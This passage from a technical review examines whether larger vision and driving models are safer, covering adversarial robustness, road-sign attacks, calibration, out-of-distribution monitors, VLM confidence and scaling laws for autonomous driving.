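These alterations were not tuned to each model's weaknesses. The test therefore resembles the earlier ones with fog and blur, and it gives little evidence about the worst case. In the invented example at the start of this section, a model could halve its errors on such pictures and remain just as easy to attack. Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether the trends would hold against attacks that exploit a model's internal calculations.

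The effect of size is also uncertain, because the models differed in design, training method and choice of images. Attacks succeeded least often against the largest DINOv2 model (10.3%), which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did no better. The four DINOv2 models all trained on the same images, and the larger ones resisted attacks better. This is stronger evidence that size helps than the overall trend across models.

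Training a ResNet-50 on masked pictures brought it close to human accuracy on pictures with other mask shapes, but did not protect it against masks in new colours. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy even with the strongest masks.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On unaltered ImageNet images, the robust models averaged 73.1% accuracy, 8.5 points below ordinary models of the same design. They therefore made nearly 50% more errors, with an error rate of about 27% instead of 18%.

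Adversarial training could make a car less safe overall. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and adversarial training raises this to 1.5%. Even if every attack had succeeded before and none succeeded afterwards, the training would reduce total misses only if attackers targeted more than about one pedestrian in 200. The training is more likely to help if a function is easy to attack and less sensitive to ordinary errors, or if scale reduces the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. The robust model of Wu and colleagues has 95.8% accuracy on these pictures, compared with 87.1% for the best RobustBench entry from 2018.

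### Road signs and other physical objects

An attacker who alters a road sign cannot control each pixel that reaches the car, because distance, angle and light change the picture. The alteration has to work despite these changes. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes printed signs that misled several academic sign classifiers at various distances and angles, but the prints were much smaller than real signs, and the classifiers were not part of a car.

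In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four models of real cars on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs with alterations meant to hide them from the recognition system. They drew on attacks that other researchers had developed on public vision models. Of 30 combinations of car model, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car.

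One likely reason for the low rate is that many commercial systems store the location of a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work in every frame where the system could otherwise detect it. If an altered sign fooled the detector in 90% of frames, independently, it would stay hidden for 20 frames in a row only 12% of the time. Storing detections makes fake signs more effective, because one false detection is enough. A fake sign with a 10% chance of being detected in each frame would succeed within 20 frames 88% of the time. Real frames are not independent, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

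This protection comes from the design of the whole system, not from a larger model. It also works better for signs than for pedestrians, because pedestrians move. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary tracking typically keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds.

The CIFAR-10 results apply only partly to such attacks. In those tests, each colour value could change only slightly, whereas a sticker can change a small area completely, so a model that resists one kind of alteration may still fail on the other. The road test could not relate the attack's success to model size because the car makers' models are secret. A deliberate attack also changes the risk calculation. How often a situation occurs normally depends on the road, but an attacker can choose a busy junction, where every passing car with the same model may make the same mistake.

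## Whether larger models know when they are wrong

A perception error does less harm if the system has some warning of it. If a car's detector reports low confidence about a shape at the roadside, the car can slow from 50 to 30 km/h, which cuts its braking distance by nearly two thirds. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the car can also rely more on its other sensors. Similarly, a diagnostic system can pass an uncertain scan to a doctor.

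The less accurate of two models can be the safer one if it has low confidence in more of its errors. Suppose one model misreads 2% of scans, always with high confidence. Another misreads 4% but has low confidence in three quarters of those cases. If doctors review every low-confidence scan and correct the errors, the first model leaves 20 errors per 1,000 scans and the second leaves 10. However, the doctors will also spend time reviewing some scans that the second model read correctly but with low confidence.

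### Calibration, selection and unfamiliar inputs

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, gives the example of a model that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 70%. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the patients who get that figure have the disease. To measure the mismatch, testers group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

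ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and n is the total. Here is an invented set of 100 predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The ECE is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the first group and well calibrated in the second.

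In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. With a threshold of 0.9, the model in the table has a coverage of 80% and an accuracy of 85% on the cases it answers, compared with 80% on all cases. The gain in accuracy depends on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

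A well-calibrated model can still be bad at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones by confidence. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) describe a model that is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Another model is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. Its calibration error is 0.40, but rejecting answers with confidence below 0.5 removes every mistake.

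Both measures are meant for inputs whose correct label is on the model's list. A detector trained on cars, pedestrians and cyclists has no correct label for a loose horse, so developers add a monitor that scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If the monitor raises an alarm on 90 of 100 unfamiliar objects and on 50 of 1,000 familiar ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Researchers use AUROC here too, where it is the chance that the monitor scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one.

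### Overconfidence in larger networks

Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network from the 1990s with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. When the researchers made ResNets deeper or wider, the error rate fell and the calibration error grew substantially.

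They trace this to the training loss, which for each image is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, although the answer was already right. A network large enough to classify nearly all its training images correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss just by becoming more confident, which makes it overconfident on new images.

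They recommend temperature scaling, a remedy that requires one extra number, T. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by T before this conversion, with T chosen on images kept out of training. With two classes and scores of 4 and 1, the confidence falls from 95% at T = 1 to 82% at T = 2, but the predicted class stays the same.

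### Size and calibration in newer designs

Four years later, the link between size and overconfidence looked much weaker. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The newest, including Vision Transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Within most families, larger models still had a slightly higher calibration error on ordinary ImageNet pictures. That trend is fragile, because in one family the relation between accuracy and calibration error reversed when the researchers changed the number of confidence groups.

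On strongly blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded pictures, size had the opposite effect. Calibration got worse for all models, but more slowly for larger ones in most families. This is encouraging for cars, which need a reliable confidence score most when the view is poor. Naganuma's study of 100 models found the same trend on unfamiliar kinds of image. However, accuracy and calibration were closely linked on the shifted data, so much of the improvement may come from larger models making fewer mistakes.

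More pre-training data raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. For a ResNet-50 from the BiT family, the expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with 1.3 million pre-training images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. For a larger BiT network, the ECE at the same three dataset sizes was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. Neither model size nor pre-training explained the differences in calibration between families, and Minderer and colleagues suspect that network design matters more.

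They also asked which of two BiT models a hospital should prefer if it can send doubtful cases to a doctor at a fixed cost. One model's error rate was eight percentage points lower than the other's, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. This more accurate model was cheaper as long as it sent no more than 70% of cases to the doctor. A small loss in calibration is therefore a poor reason to reject a larger model.

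*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that current classifiers, unlike earlier ones, are consistently underconfident on images similar to their training data, which would make a car too cautious. Recalibration corrected this, but it helped less the more the test images differed from the training data, and in extreme cases it made calibration worse. A correction fitted in clear weather could therefore make a car's confidence estimates less reliable in a snowstorm.

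### Ranking in 523 classifiers

Galil and colleagues tested 523 public ImageNet classifiers and found almost no correlation between the number of parameters and calibration error. Within a single model family the correlation was usually strong, but its direction varied. Larger models in the DLA family had worse calibration and better ranking, while the XCiT family showed the opposite.

A large Vision Transformer did best on ranking, with an AUROC of 0.885. Plex, a family designed for good uncertainty estimates and pre-trained on four billion images, improved only from 0.867 to 0.877 between its smallest and largest versions. Eighteen Vision Transformers pre-trained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k, including ones with 22 and 36 million parameters, scored higher than the largest Plex.

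These differences greatly affect selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. One Vision Transformer reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images where it was most confident, and 95% on the top 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, another large network, could not reach 95% at any coverage because some of its most confident answers were wrong, so raising the threshold would not have made it safe. A less accurate Vision Transformer stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%.

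In pairs of models that differed in only one training method, distillation improved ranking and calibration more than pre-training on a larger dataset or adversarial training did. It helped even when the teacher's uncertainty estimates were much worse than the student's. This is encouraging for the distilled models that run in cars, although Waymo's published results for its distilled detector include no measure of confidence.

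Temperature scaling usually improved both calibration and the ranking of images by confidence. It rescales the scores of all 1,000 classes, which can change the ranking because it affects confidence differently for an image with one strong rival class than for an image with many weak ones. The researchers could not explain why some training recipes produced Vision Transformers with excellent uncertainty estimates and similar recipes did not.

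### Recognizing what was not in the training classes

Pre-training has a clearer benefit for unfamiliar objects. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned networks on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested whether they could pick out pictures from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are different but similar. The monitor measured the distance from the network's internal representation of a picture to the centre of the nearest known class, allowing for the normal spread. A pre-trained Vision Transformer reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with an earlier best of about 0.85.

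| Network, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | Accuracy on familiar classes | AUROC for unfamiliar classes |
|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 0.817 |
| BiT ResNet-101, three times as wide | 91.6% | 0.901 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 0.955 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 0.931 |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained without labels | 89.0% | 0.888 |

The larger BiT network did better than the smaller one, but worse than a Vision Transformer of about the same accuracy. The models in the last two rows also match in accuracy, and the labels used in pre-training raised AUROC by 0.043 between them. When the researchers swapped the two datasets, making CIFAR-10 the familiar one, the larger BiT network did slightly worse than the smaller one.

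Adding one picture of each unfamiliar class raised AUROC further, to 0.987, and adding ten raised it to 0.995. A developer who has found one overturned trailer in the recordings should therefore add it to the monitor's training data immediately. Detecting an object without any earlier example remains the hard case. The test makes this easier than it would be on the road, because ImageNet-21k contains many pictures of the same animals and vehicles that are treated as unfamiliar.

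Even good monitors fail when a new object looks like a known one. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 classifiers and, for each one, sorted thousands of unfamiliar classes by its confidence on them. Every model was close to chance at detecting the group of unfamiliar classes on which it was most confident. All of the models labeled more than half the pictures of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, which look almost identical. Models with higher accuracy tended to detect unfamiliar classes better, and distillation also helped.

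*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares a simple distance monitor with a more elaborate one on three sizes of DINOv3, a general vision model used without fine-tuning. On a hard ImageNet test, the average AUROC gap between the monitors shrank from 0.093 for the small model to 0.037 for the medium one and 0.005 for the large one. Elaborate monitors are therefore less necessary with a larger model, though the hard cases remained hard for both monitors.

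Fine-tuning such a model for a task can undo some of the benefit. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the earlier DINOv2, without fine-tuning, detected unfamiliar images far better than other general models. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four test sets. Fort's team got its best results after fine-tuning, but on a much narrower set of classes. A car maker would have to retest the monitor after every round of training.

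### Two kinds of confidence in vision-language models

A user can ask a VLM to state its confidence as a number, or a developer can read the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) compared these two signals in two sizes of Qwen2-VL, on 100 food photographs that software had darkened, blurred, overexposed or otherwise degraded. The 4-bit versions store each parameter in four bits instead of 16 to save memory.

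| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, word probabilities | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 90.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 2 billion, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 7 billion, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The word probabilities were a far better guide to mistakes in the larger 4-bit model than in the smaller one, while the stated numbers were only a little better. Ferdous concludes that scale improves the internal signal. But the small model already scored 0.95 before compression, so much of the apparent gain from size could come from the larger model tolerating compression better. Testing the seven-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would separate the two effects, but the study did not do this. It does show that a developer who compresses a model to fit a small computer may lose only 1.6 points of accuracy and hardly notice the damage to the model's confidence.

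The effect on safety appeared when Ferdous set a threshold for answering on clear pictures and used the same threshold on degraded ones. Under strong glare, the small 4-bit model answered 65% of the questions and got 12% of all questions wrong. The larger model answered only 44% and made no mistakes. It also made no mistakes on the darkest pictures, but it answered only about 39 questions there, so its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

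Results for larger models are less favourable on medical questions. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) asked eight VLMs about X-rays and other scans. They asked each model every question 20 times and used the agreement among its answers as its confidence. The table shows how far average confidence exceeded accuracy, in percentage points.

| Family | 2 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–38 billion |
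|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 29.8 | 33.8 | 30.4 |
| InternVL3 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | | 20.6 | 27.9 |

Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 56% to 65% as model size increased, but its confidence rose just as much. The largest model's confidence averaged 95%, yet it got more than a third of the questions wrong.

Correcting a model's stated confidence afterwards worked much better than using a larger model. For models of seven to eight billion parameters, a curve fitted to held-out questions cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.24 to 0.04 on yes-or-no and similar questions, and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open ones. Such a curve turns every 0.95 into, say, 0.65, so it does not change how the answers rank by confidence and cannot help separate right answers from wrong ones. Byun and colleagues improved the ranking by adding a signal that estimates whether an answer depends on the image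 at all, which raised AUROC by an average of 0.053.

Training can also target confidence directly. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a method that gave consistent gains in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that models trained to reason about images had better-calibrated stated confidence than ordinary chat models, whose ECE was above 0.25 in most tests.

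### VLMs as safety monitors for robots

In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language models of seven to eight billion parameters as monitors for mobile robots. Using camera frames from 25 recordings, the models classified each situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, without any training for the task. A situation was unsafe if the robot touched a person or obstacle, or was closer to one than a limit of 35 to 60 centimetres, depending on the robot.

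The best accuracy was 73.4%. Always answering "safe" would have done nearly as well, since 71.6% of the 34,912 frames were safe. No model recognized more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames in any set-up.

Qwen2.5-VL tended to be more confident when it was right, and the correlations between confidence and correctness were about 0.3 when it was given only camera images. For InternVL the correlation was negative in most set-ups and reached −0.52, so a robot that relied on its more confident answers would have used the ones more likely to be wrong. The two models are about the same size, so size cannot explain the difference.

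The researchers also counted "potentially unsafe" answers as early warnings. In the best set-ups, at least one warning came before 84 of the 86 unsafe events, but a model that warned all the time would score 86. When warnings counted only if they came within the last five seconds that still left time to stop, the best result was 19 of 86. In that set-up, the warning came too early for 49 events and too late for 11, and seven had no warning. The study did not vary model size, and monitors trained on robot data might do far better.

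### Better doubt or fewer errors

A larger model can leave fewer undetected errors even if its confidence is no better at distinguishing errors from correct answers. If it makes half as many errors as a smaller model, and a doctor's review of low-confidence scans still catches 60% of them, the number of missed errors also halves. To test whether confidence gets better at identifying errors, researchers have to compare models of equal accuracy or control for accuracy statistically.

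The evidence that scale helps on that stricter question is weak. Galil found strong effects of size in both directions, and models remained overconfident on medical questions as their accuracy rose. Where larger models did better, their higher accuracy often explains much of the improvement. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025), a study of systems that spot unusual features such as defects in manufactured objects, reports that the ImageNet accuracy of the underlying model accounts for 91% of the variation in the systems' performance. The best evidence that scale helps independently of accuracy comes from calibration on degraded images, but calibration is strongly linked to accuracy there too.

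Models of similar accuracy differ widely in their uncertainty. These differences vary with network type, the use of labels in pre-training, distillation, compression and recalibration, most of which a developer can change without making the model larger. None of these studies measured a three-dimensional driving detector, whose confidence scores must also account for uncertainty about a box's position and the possibility that an object has no box.

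### Why most alarms are false

A monitor for rare objects can also raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because so few frames contain such objects. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar objects, has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and meets an unfamiliar object in one of every 10,000 frames. In a million frames, it would correctly flag about 95 of the 100 that contain an unfamiliar object and wrongly flag about 50,000 of the 999,900 that don't.

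| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object | 100 | 95 |
| Nothing unfamiliar | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about one in 500. At ten frames per second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds on average, and it cannot brake for each one. The robots in Farooq's study were in an unsafe situation in 4% of frames. At that rate, about 45% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

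This monitor would score very well on a benchmark. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detection rate of 95% with a false-alarm rate of 5% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99, higher than the 0.96 that Fort and colleagues reached without examples. The developer could raise the threshold until half of the alarms were correct, but under the same assumption the monitor would then catch only about a fifth of the unfamiliar objects.

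Waiting for several alarms in a row is a better solution if false alarms are brief. If frames were independent, three alarms in a row would occur for 86% of unfamiliar objects and in about one of 8,000 ordinary cases, so roughly four in ten of these triple alarms would be real. But frames are not independent, and a strange shadow that triggers the monitor once will probably trigger it again a tenth of a second later.

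How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the system responds to them. A car can ease off the accelerator far more often than it can make an emergency stop. A hospital that sends every flagged scan to a radiologist would have to review about one scan in 20, which may be manageable even if nearly all of them are ordinary.

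## From better models to fewer driving failures

Whether a car crashes depends on what it does as well as on what its detector reports. Many driving systems also use a prediction model, which sits between the detector and the planner and estimates where each road user will go. Each stage can enlarge an error from the previous stage or make it harmless.

### How a small error grows

Prediction can enlarge a position error because it calculates speed from changes in position. Suppose a detector places a cyclist 30 centimetres too far to the left in one frame and in the right place a tenth of a second later. Based on those two frames alone, the cyclist is moving sideways at three metres per second, and the predicted position three seconds ahead is nine metres off. Trackers average over several frames to prevent this. The planner can also make the error harmless, for example by keeping far enough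 from the cyclist that the wrong prediction doesn't change the car's path.

Errors can also build up over time once the car acts on them. In an open-loop test, a driving model receives recorded scenes, and testers compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. A bad plan doesn't affect what the model receives next, because the recording is fixed. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the car follows the plan, so the next input depends on where the car ends up.

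At 100 km/h, a heading error of one degree moves a car sideways by about half a metre per second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane reaches the line in under two seconds unless the model corrects the error. But recordings of careful drivers contain few pictures taken from the edge of a lane with the car pointing outwards, so a model that learned from them may be least reliable where it most needs to correct itself. Researchers call this problem, in which a model's own actions lead it into situations that its training data lacks, covariate shift.

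A simple calculation shows how much recovery matters. Let ε be the chance per frame of a mistake that takes the car into unfamiliar situations, and let T be the number of frames in a drive. If the car always recovers at once, the expected number of bad frames is εT. If it never recovers, a mistake at frame t spoils all the remaining frames, and the expected number is about

Σₜ ε(T − t) ≈ εT²/2.

A model that makes one mistake in 10,000 frames averages 0.03 bad frames over a 30-second drive at ten frames per second if it recovers from mistakes, and 4.5 if it doesn't. Halving the mistake rate halves both numbers, whereas learning to recover lowers the second 150-fold.

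Errors in speed can build up too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe a car that drives slightly too slowly, which barely affects its score in a four-second open-loop test. Over a whole route, the car misses a green light, waits through the red one and eventually runs out of time. They offer this as a plausible mechanism but did not test it.

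### More data without longer drives

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models that turn a camera image directly into a path, with no separate detector or prediction stage. The models also receive the car's speed and acceleration and an instruction, such as to take an upcoming turn. The researchers used two image encoders, ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and ResNet-50 with 24 million. The training sets doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours, using recordings from more than ten countries.

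The main measure was the distance between the car's planned and actual positions after three seconds. The table shows the results for ResNet-18. The last column gives the error floor as a share of the highest measured error.

| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error at 8,192 hours | Exponent | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.88 m | 0.41 | 55% |
| Lane change | 3.0% | 1.54 m | 0.35 | 64% |
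| Turn | 5.2% | 1.73 m | 0.11 | 58% |

Halving the removable part of the error takes about five times as much data for lane keeping and seven times as much for lane changes. The exponent for turns is not comparable because the researchers fitted turns with a different formula. In the fit for turns, the error falls slowly and then flattens after roughly 2,500 hours.

Naumann and colleagues also checked whether such fits can predict how much data a developer will need. A curve fitted to the results from training sets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that the model would reach an overall error of 0.936 metres with 2,593 hours of data, but the model needed 4,096 hours. For turns, the curve predicted that the model would reach a given error with 2,789 hours, but it needed 8,192. Seven of eight such predictions were too low.

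With all ten training sets included in the fit, the researchers estimated that lowering the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data. A 3% reduction would take 29,000 hours and a 5% reduction 273,000, which is more than 30 times the data they had. A 5% reduction is less than five centimetres. According to the fit, even unlimited data would lower the error by only about 7%.

These estimates apply only to the smaller encoder, ResNet-18. ResNet-50 matched its best overall error with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192, so some of the extra data was needed only because the model was small. At 512 hours, adding cameras that face left and right lowered the error on lane changes and turns by 4 to 5% but made almost no difference to lane keeping.

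A newer driving model with 500 million parameters shows similar flattening. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports an error of 0.880 metres after training on 500,000 video segments and 0.874 metres after training on two million, with the same number of training steps. Four times as much data lowered the error by less than 1%.

The NVIDIA team then tested its models in a photorealistic driving simulator, in two motorway scenarios with little traffic, and measured the average distance before the car left the drivable area. This distance grew with more training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre, or 36 seconds of driving at 100 km/h. Between 256 and 8,192 hours, the fitted open-loop error fell by about another 16%, with no matching gain in the simulator.

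### Fewer simulated failures with more compute

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo got a more encouraging result with a different kind of model, which takes processed perception data rather than images. This data describes the past five seconds, including the position, size, heading and speed of other road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights. The model predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds, one small step at a time, much as a language model predicts one word after another. The training data covers 447,000 hours of human driving.

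The team trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute. The combinations of model size and data with the lowest loss at each level followed

parameters ∝ C^0.63 and training examples ∝ C^0.44,

where C is the training compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. (The two factors multiply to about 12 instead of 10 because the exponents are estimates, with margins of 0.08 and 0.06.) The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same compute, which makes them easier to run in a car.

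Loss fell as a power law in compute, but the curve bent in a way that suggests loss has a floor. The researchers suspect that the limited perception data, the limited size of the dataset and overlap between training examples all contribute to this floor. If so, passing on more detail from perception could lower it, but they did not test this. Their models predicted the movements of Waymo's own car better than those of other vehicles. The researchers attribute this to the car's own movements being recorded without perception errors, though its trained drivers may also be more predictable than other drivers.

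To test how well the models drove, the researchers briefly trained each one further to follow a route, then ran it in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the other road users replayed recordings and others reacted to the car. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, and the software picked one that was close to the rest, with a bonus for progress. The researchers adjusted this bonus until all the models drove about equally assertively, because otherwise a model that drove too cautiously could avoid collisions just by waiting.

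The number of failed scenarios fell as training compute increased, following a power law with a floor. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The published curve combines all three kinds of failure, so it does not show how fast collisions fell, or whether they fell at all.

Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their range of compute is too short to establish a power law for driving performance. Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, presents the result less cautiously, as a sign that more data and compute can improve real-world driving. All the test driving took place in simulation. Li and colleagues got diminishing returns from training a larger detector, but Baniodeh and colleagues did not vary the perception system, so their study can't show how many driving failures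 such a detector would prevent.

Generating more possible paths can partly replace a larger model. In open-loop tests of three model sizes, the Waymo team raised the number of paths from 8 to 1,024 and then grouped them into six. With more paths, one of the six was more likely to be close to the path the road user took, and a small model could compete with a larger one. The gains shrank as the number of paths grew, and past a certain point the larger model did better with the same inference compute. The team did not test whether more paths reduced closed-loop failures, which also depend on whether the planner chooses a safe response to the predicted paths.

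### Why the studies disagree

The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | NVIDIA | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Camera image and the car's current motion | Processed perception data from the past five seconds |
| Model | Image encoder that outputs one path | Transformer that generates many possible paths |
| What grew | Mainly data, with two encoder sizes | Model size and data together |
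| Largest dataset | 8,192 hours | 447,000 hours |
| Simulator | Photorealistic images | Positions of road users, without images |
| Scenarios | Two on motorways, with little traffic | A varied set, 30 seconds each |
| Failure | Leaving the drivable area | Collision, or much more or less progress than a human |

Papers sometimes obscure this dispute in how they describe earlier results. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes NVIDIA's gains as roughly steady in both kinds of test, although the closed-loop gains stopped at 256 hours. The two teams also describe an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues differently. Naumann and colleagues say its closed-loop results leveled off early, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues cite it as evidence of a power law.

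The NVIDIA team tested two explanations for the plateau. One was that the simulator's images looked too different from real ones and hid an improvement. Varying the training images to bring them closer to the simulator's did not help. The other was that the planning part of the model was too small, but making it up to four times as wide did not help either. Neither test is conclusive, because the varied images may still have differed from the simulator's, and the wider planners all used the smaller image encoder.

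The team favors covariate shift as the explanation but did not test it. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) tested it on another system in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, by training the same model in the same simulator in several ways. A version that only imitated example drives stopped improving after about 100 million training steps. Another version, trained with a method called DAgger, drove by itself while a second model with full knowledge of the scene showed it what it should have done in each situation it reached. A third version, trained with copies of the model controlling all the vehicles, kept improving.

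Rowe and colleagues then adapted the models to camera images and tested them in a simulator built from real scenes. The imitation model scored 18.6 out of 100, the DAgger model 30.1 and the model trained with copies of itself 33.2. This is good evidence that training a model on its own mistakes reduces the problem. But Waymo's models also learned only by imitation, and their failures kept falling. Covariate shift can therefore explain NVIDIA's plateau but not, by itself, the difference between the studies.

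Waymo's design may make its models less sensitive to covariate shift. The software picks a path close to the average of 128 paths, which should filter out some odd plans. The researchers also suspect that planning in a limited set of standard steps keeps small errors from building up. The 447,000 hours of driving may also contain enough recoveries for the models to learn from, but all three explanations are guesses.

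Driving models can still plateau when they use processed perception data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, by Hyeonchang Jeon and colleagues, includes an imitation model that receives the positions of other vehicles instead of images. The table shows how often it failed in simulated scenes that were not in its training data.

| Training scenes | Collisions with vehicles | Left the road |
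|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3% | 35.2% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| 5,000 | 7.3% | 8.6% |
| 20,000 | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| 80,000 | 7.3% | 6.5% |

The collision rate did not fall overall as the training data grew from 5,000 to 80,000 scenes. Model size may be part of the reason, because this model always had 1.4 million parameters, whereas Waymo enlarged its models along with the data. A model of similar size that learned by trial and error in the simulator collided in 2.3% of scenes after training on 10,000 scenes, compared with 7.3% for the imitation model. That fits the results of Rowe and colleagues.

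Baniodeh and colleagues think earlier studies found little connection between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared models with different designs, sizes and training goals, while Waymo's study changed only the scale of one simple design. Wang and colleagues' comparison of published results for different driving models gives this some support. Among seven models, the rank correlation between open-loop distance error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with a better score. With so few models, this weak correlation could easily be chance. The model with the lowest error, UniAD, had the second-worst driving score.

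An open-loop score that also checks for collisions, road edges and progress did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. The part that counts collisions reached only 0.45, while the part that measures progress reached 0.83, partly because the closed-loop score penalizes slow driving. SafeDrive, the model with the best open-loop collision score, ranked only fifth of eight in closed-loop driving, so a high driving score does not necessarily mean a low crash risk.

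Differences in design can't explain NVIDIA's plateau, though, because that team also kept its basic design fixed while it added data. The choice of scenarios might explain it, but nobody has tested this. If nearly every model leaves the road at the same difficult bend, the distance will stay at about a kilometre however much data the developers add.

The definition of failure probably matters too. Two of Waymo's three kinds of failure measure how far the car's progress differs from a human's. Open-loop error measures something similar, so these failures should tend to become rarer as open-loop error falls. Leaving the road is not linked to open-loop error by definition in this way. Each team could check whether the definition matters, with little extra work, by applying the other's definition to its own test drives.

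### What the models represent before a crash

Hyeonchang Jeon and colleagues also tested whether more data improved their models' internal predictions of other vehicles. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read from a model's internal numbers which square of a grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Each square was 12.5 metres wide.

With more training data, the imitation model got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but not much better at picking out nearby vehicles that were about to come closer. In the runs that ended in a collision, the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres in that time, barely more than it needs for an emergency stop on a dry road. However, the probes predicted positions poorly, with F1 scores below 10% for the imitation model, which may partly explain why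 the signal was weak before then.

To test whether these predictions affect the plan, the researchers altered the internal numbers for another vehicle so that its predicted position changed, then read the car's new plan with a second probe. The plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for a third model, SMART. In some of these cases, the original prediction was wrong. Correcting it repaired the plan in 8 of 16 cases for the imitation model, 5 of 5 for the trial-and-error model and 7 of 13 for SMART.

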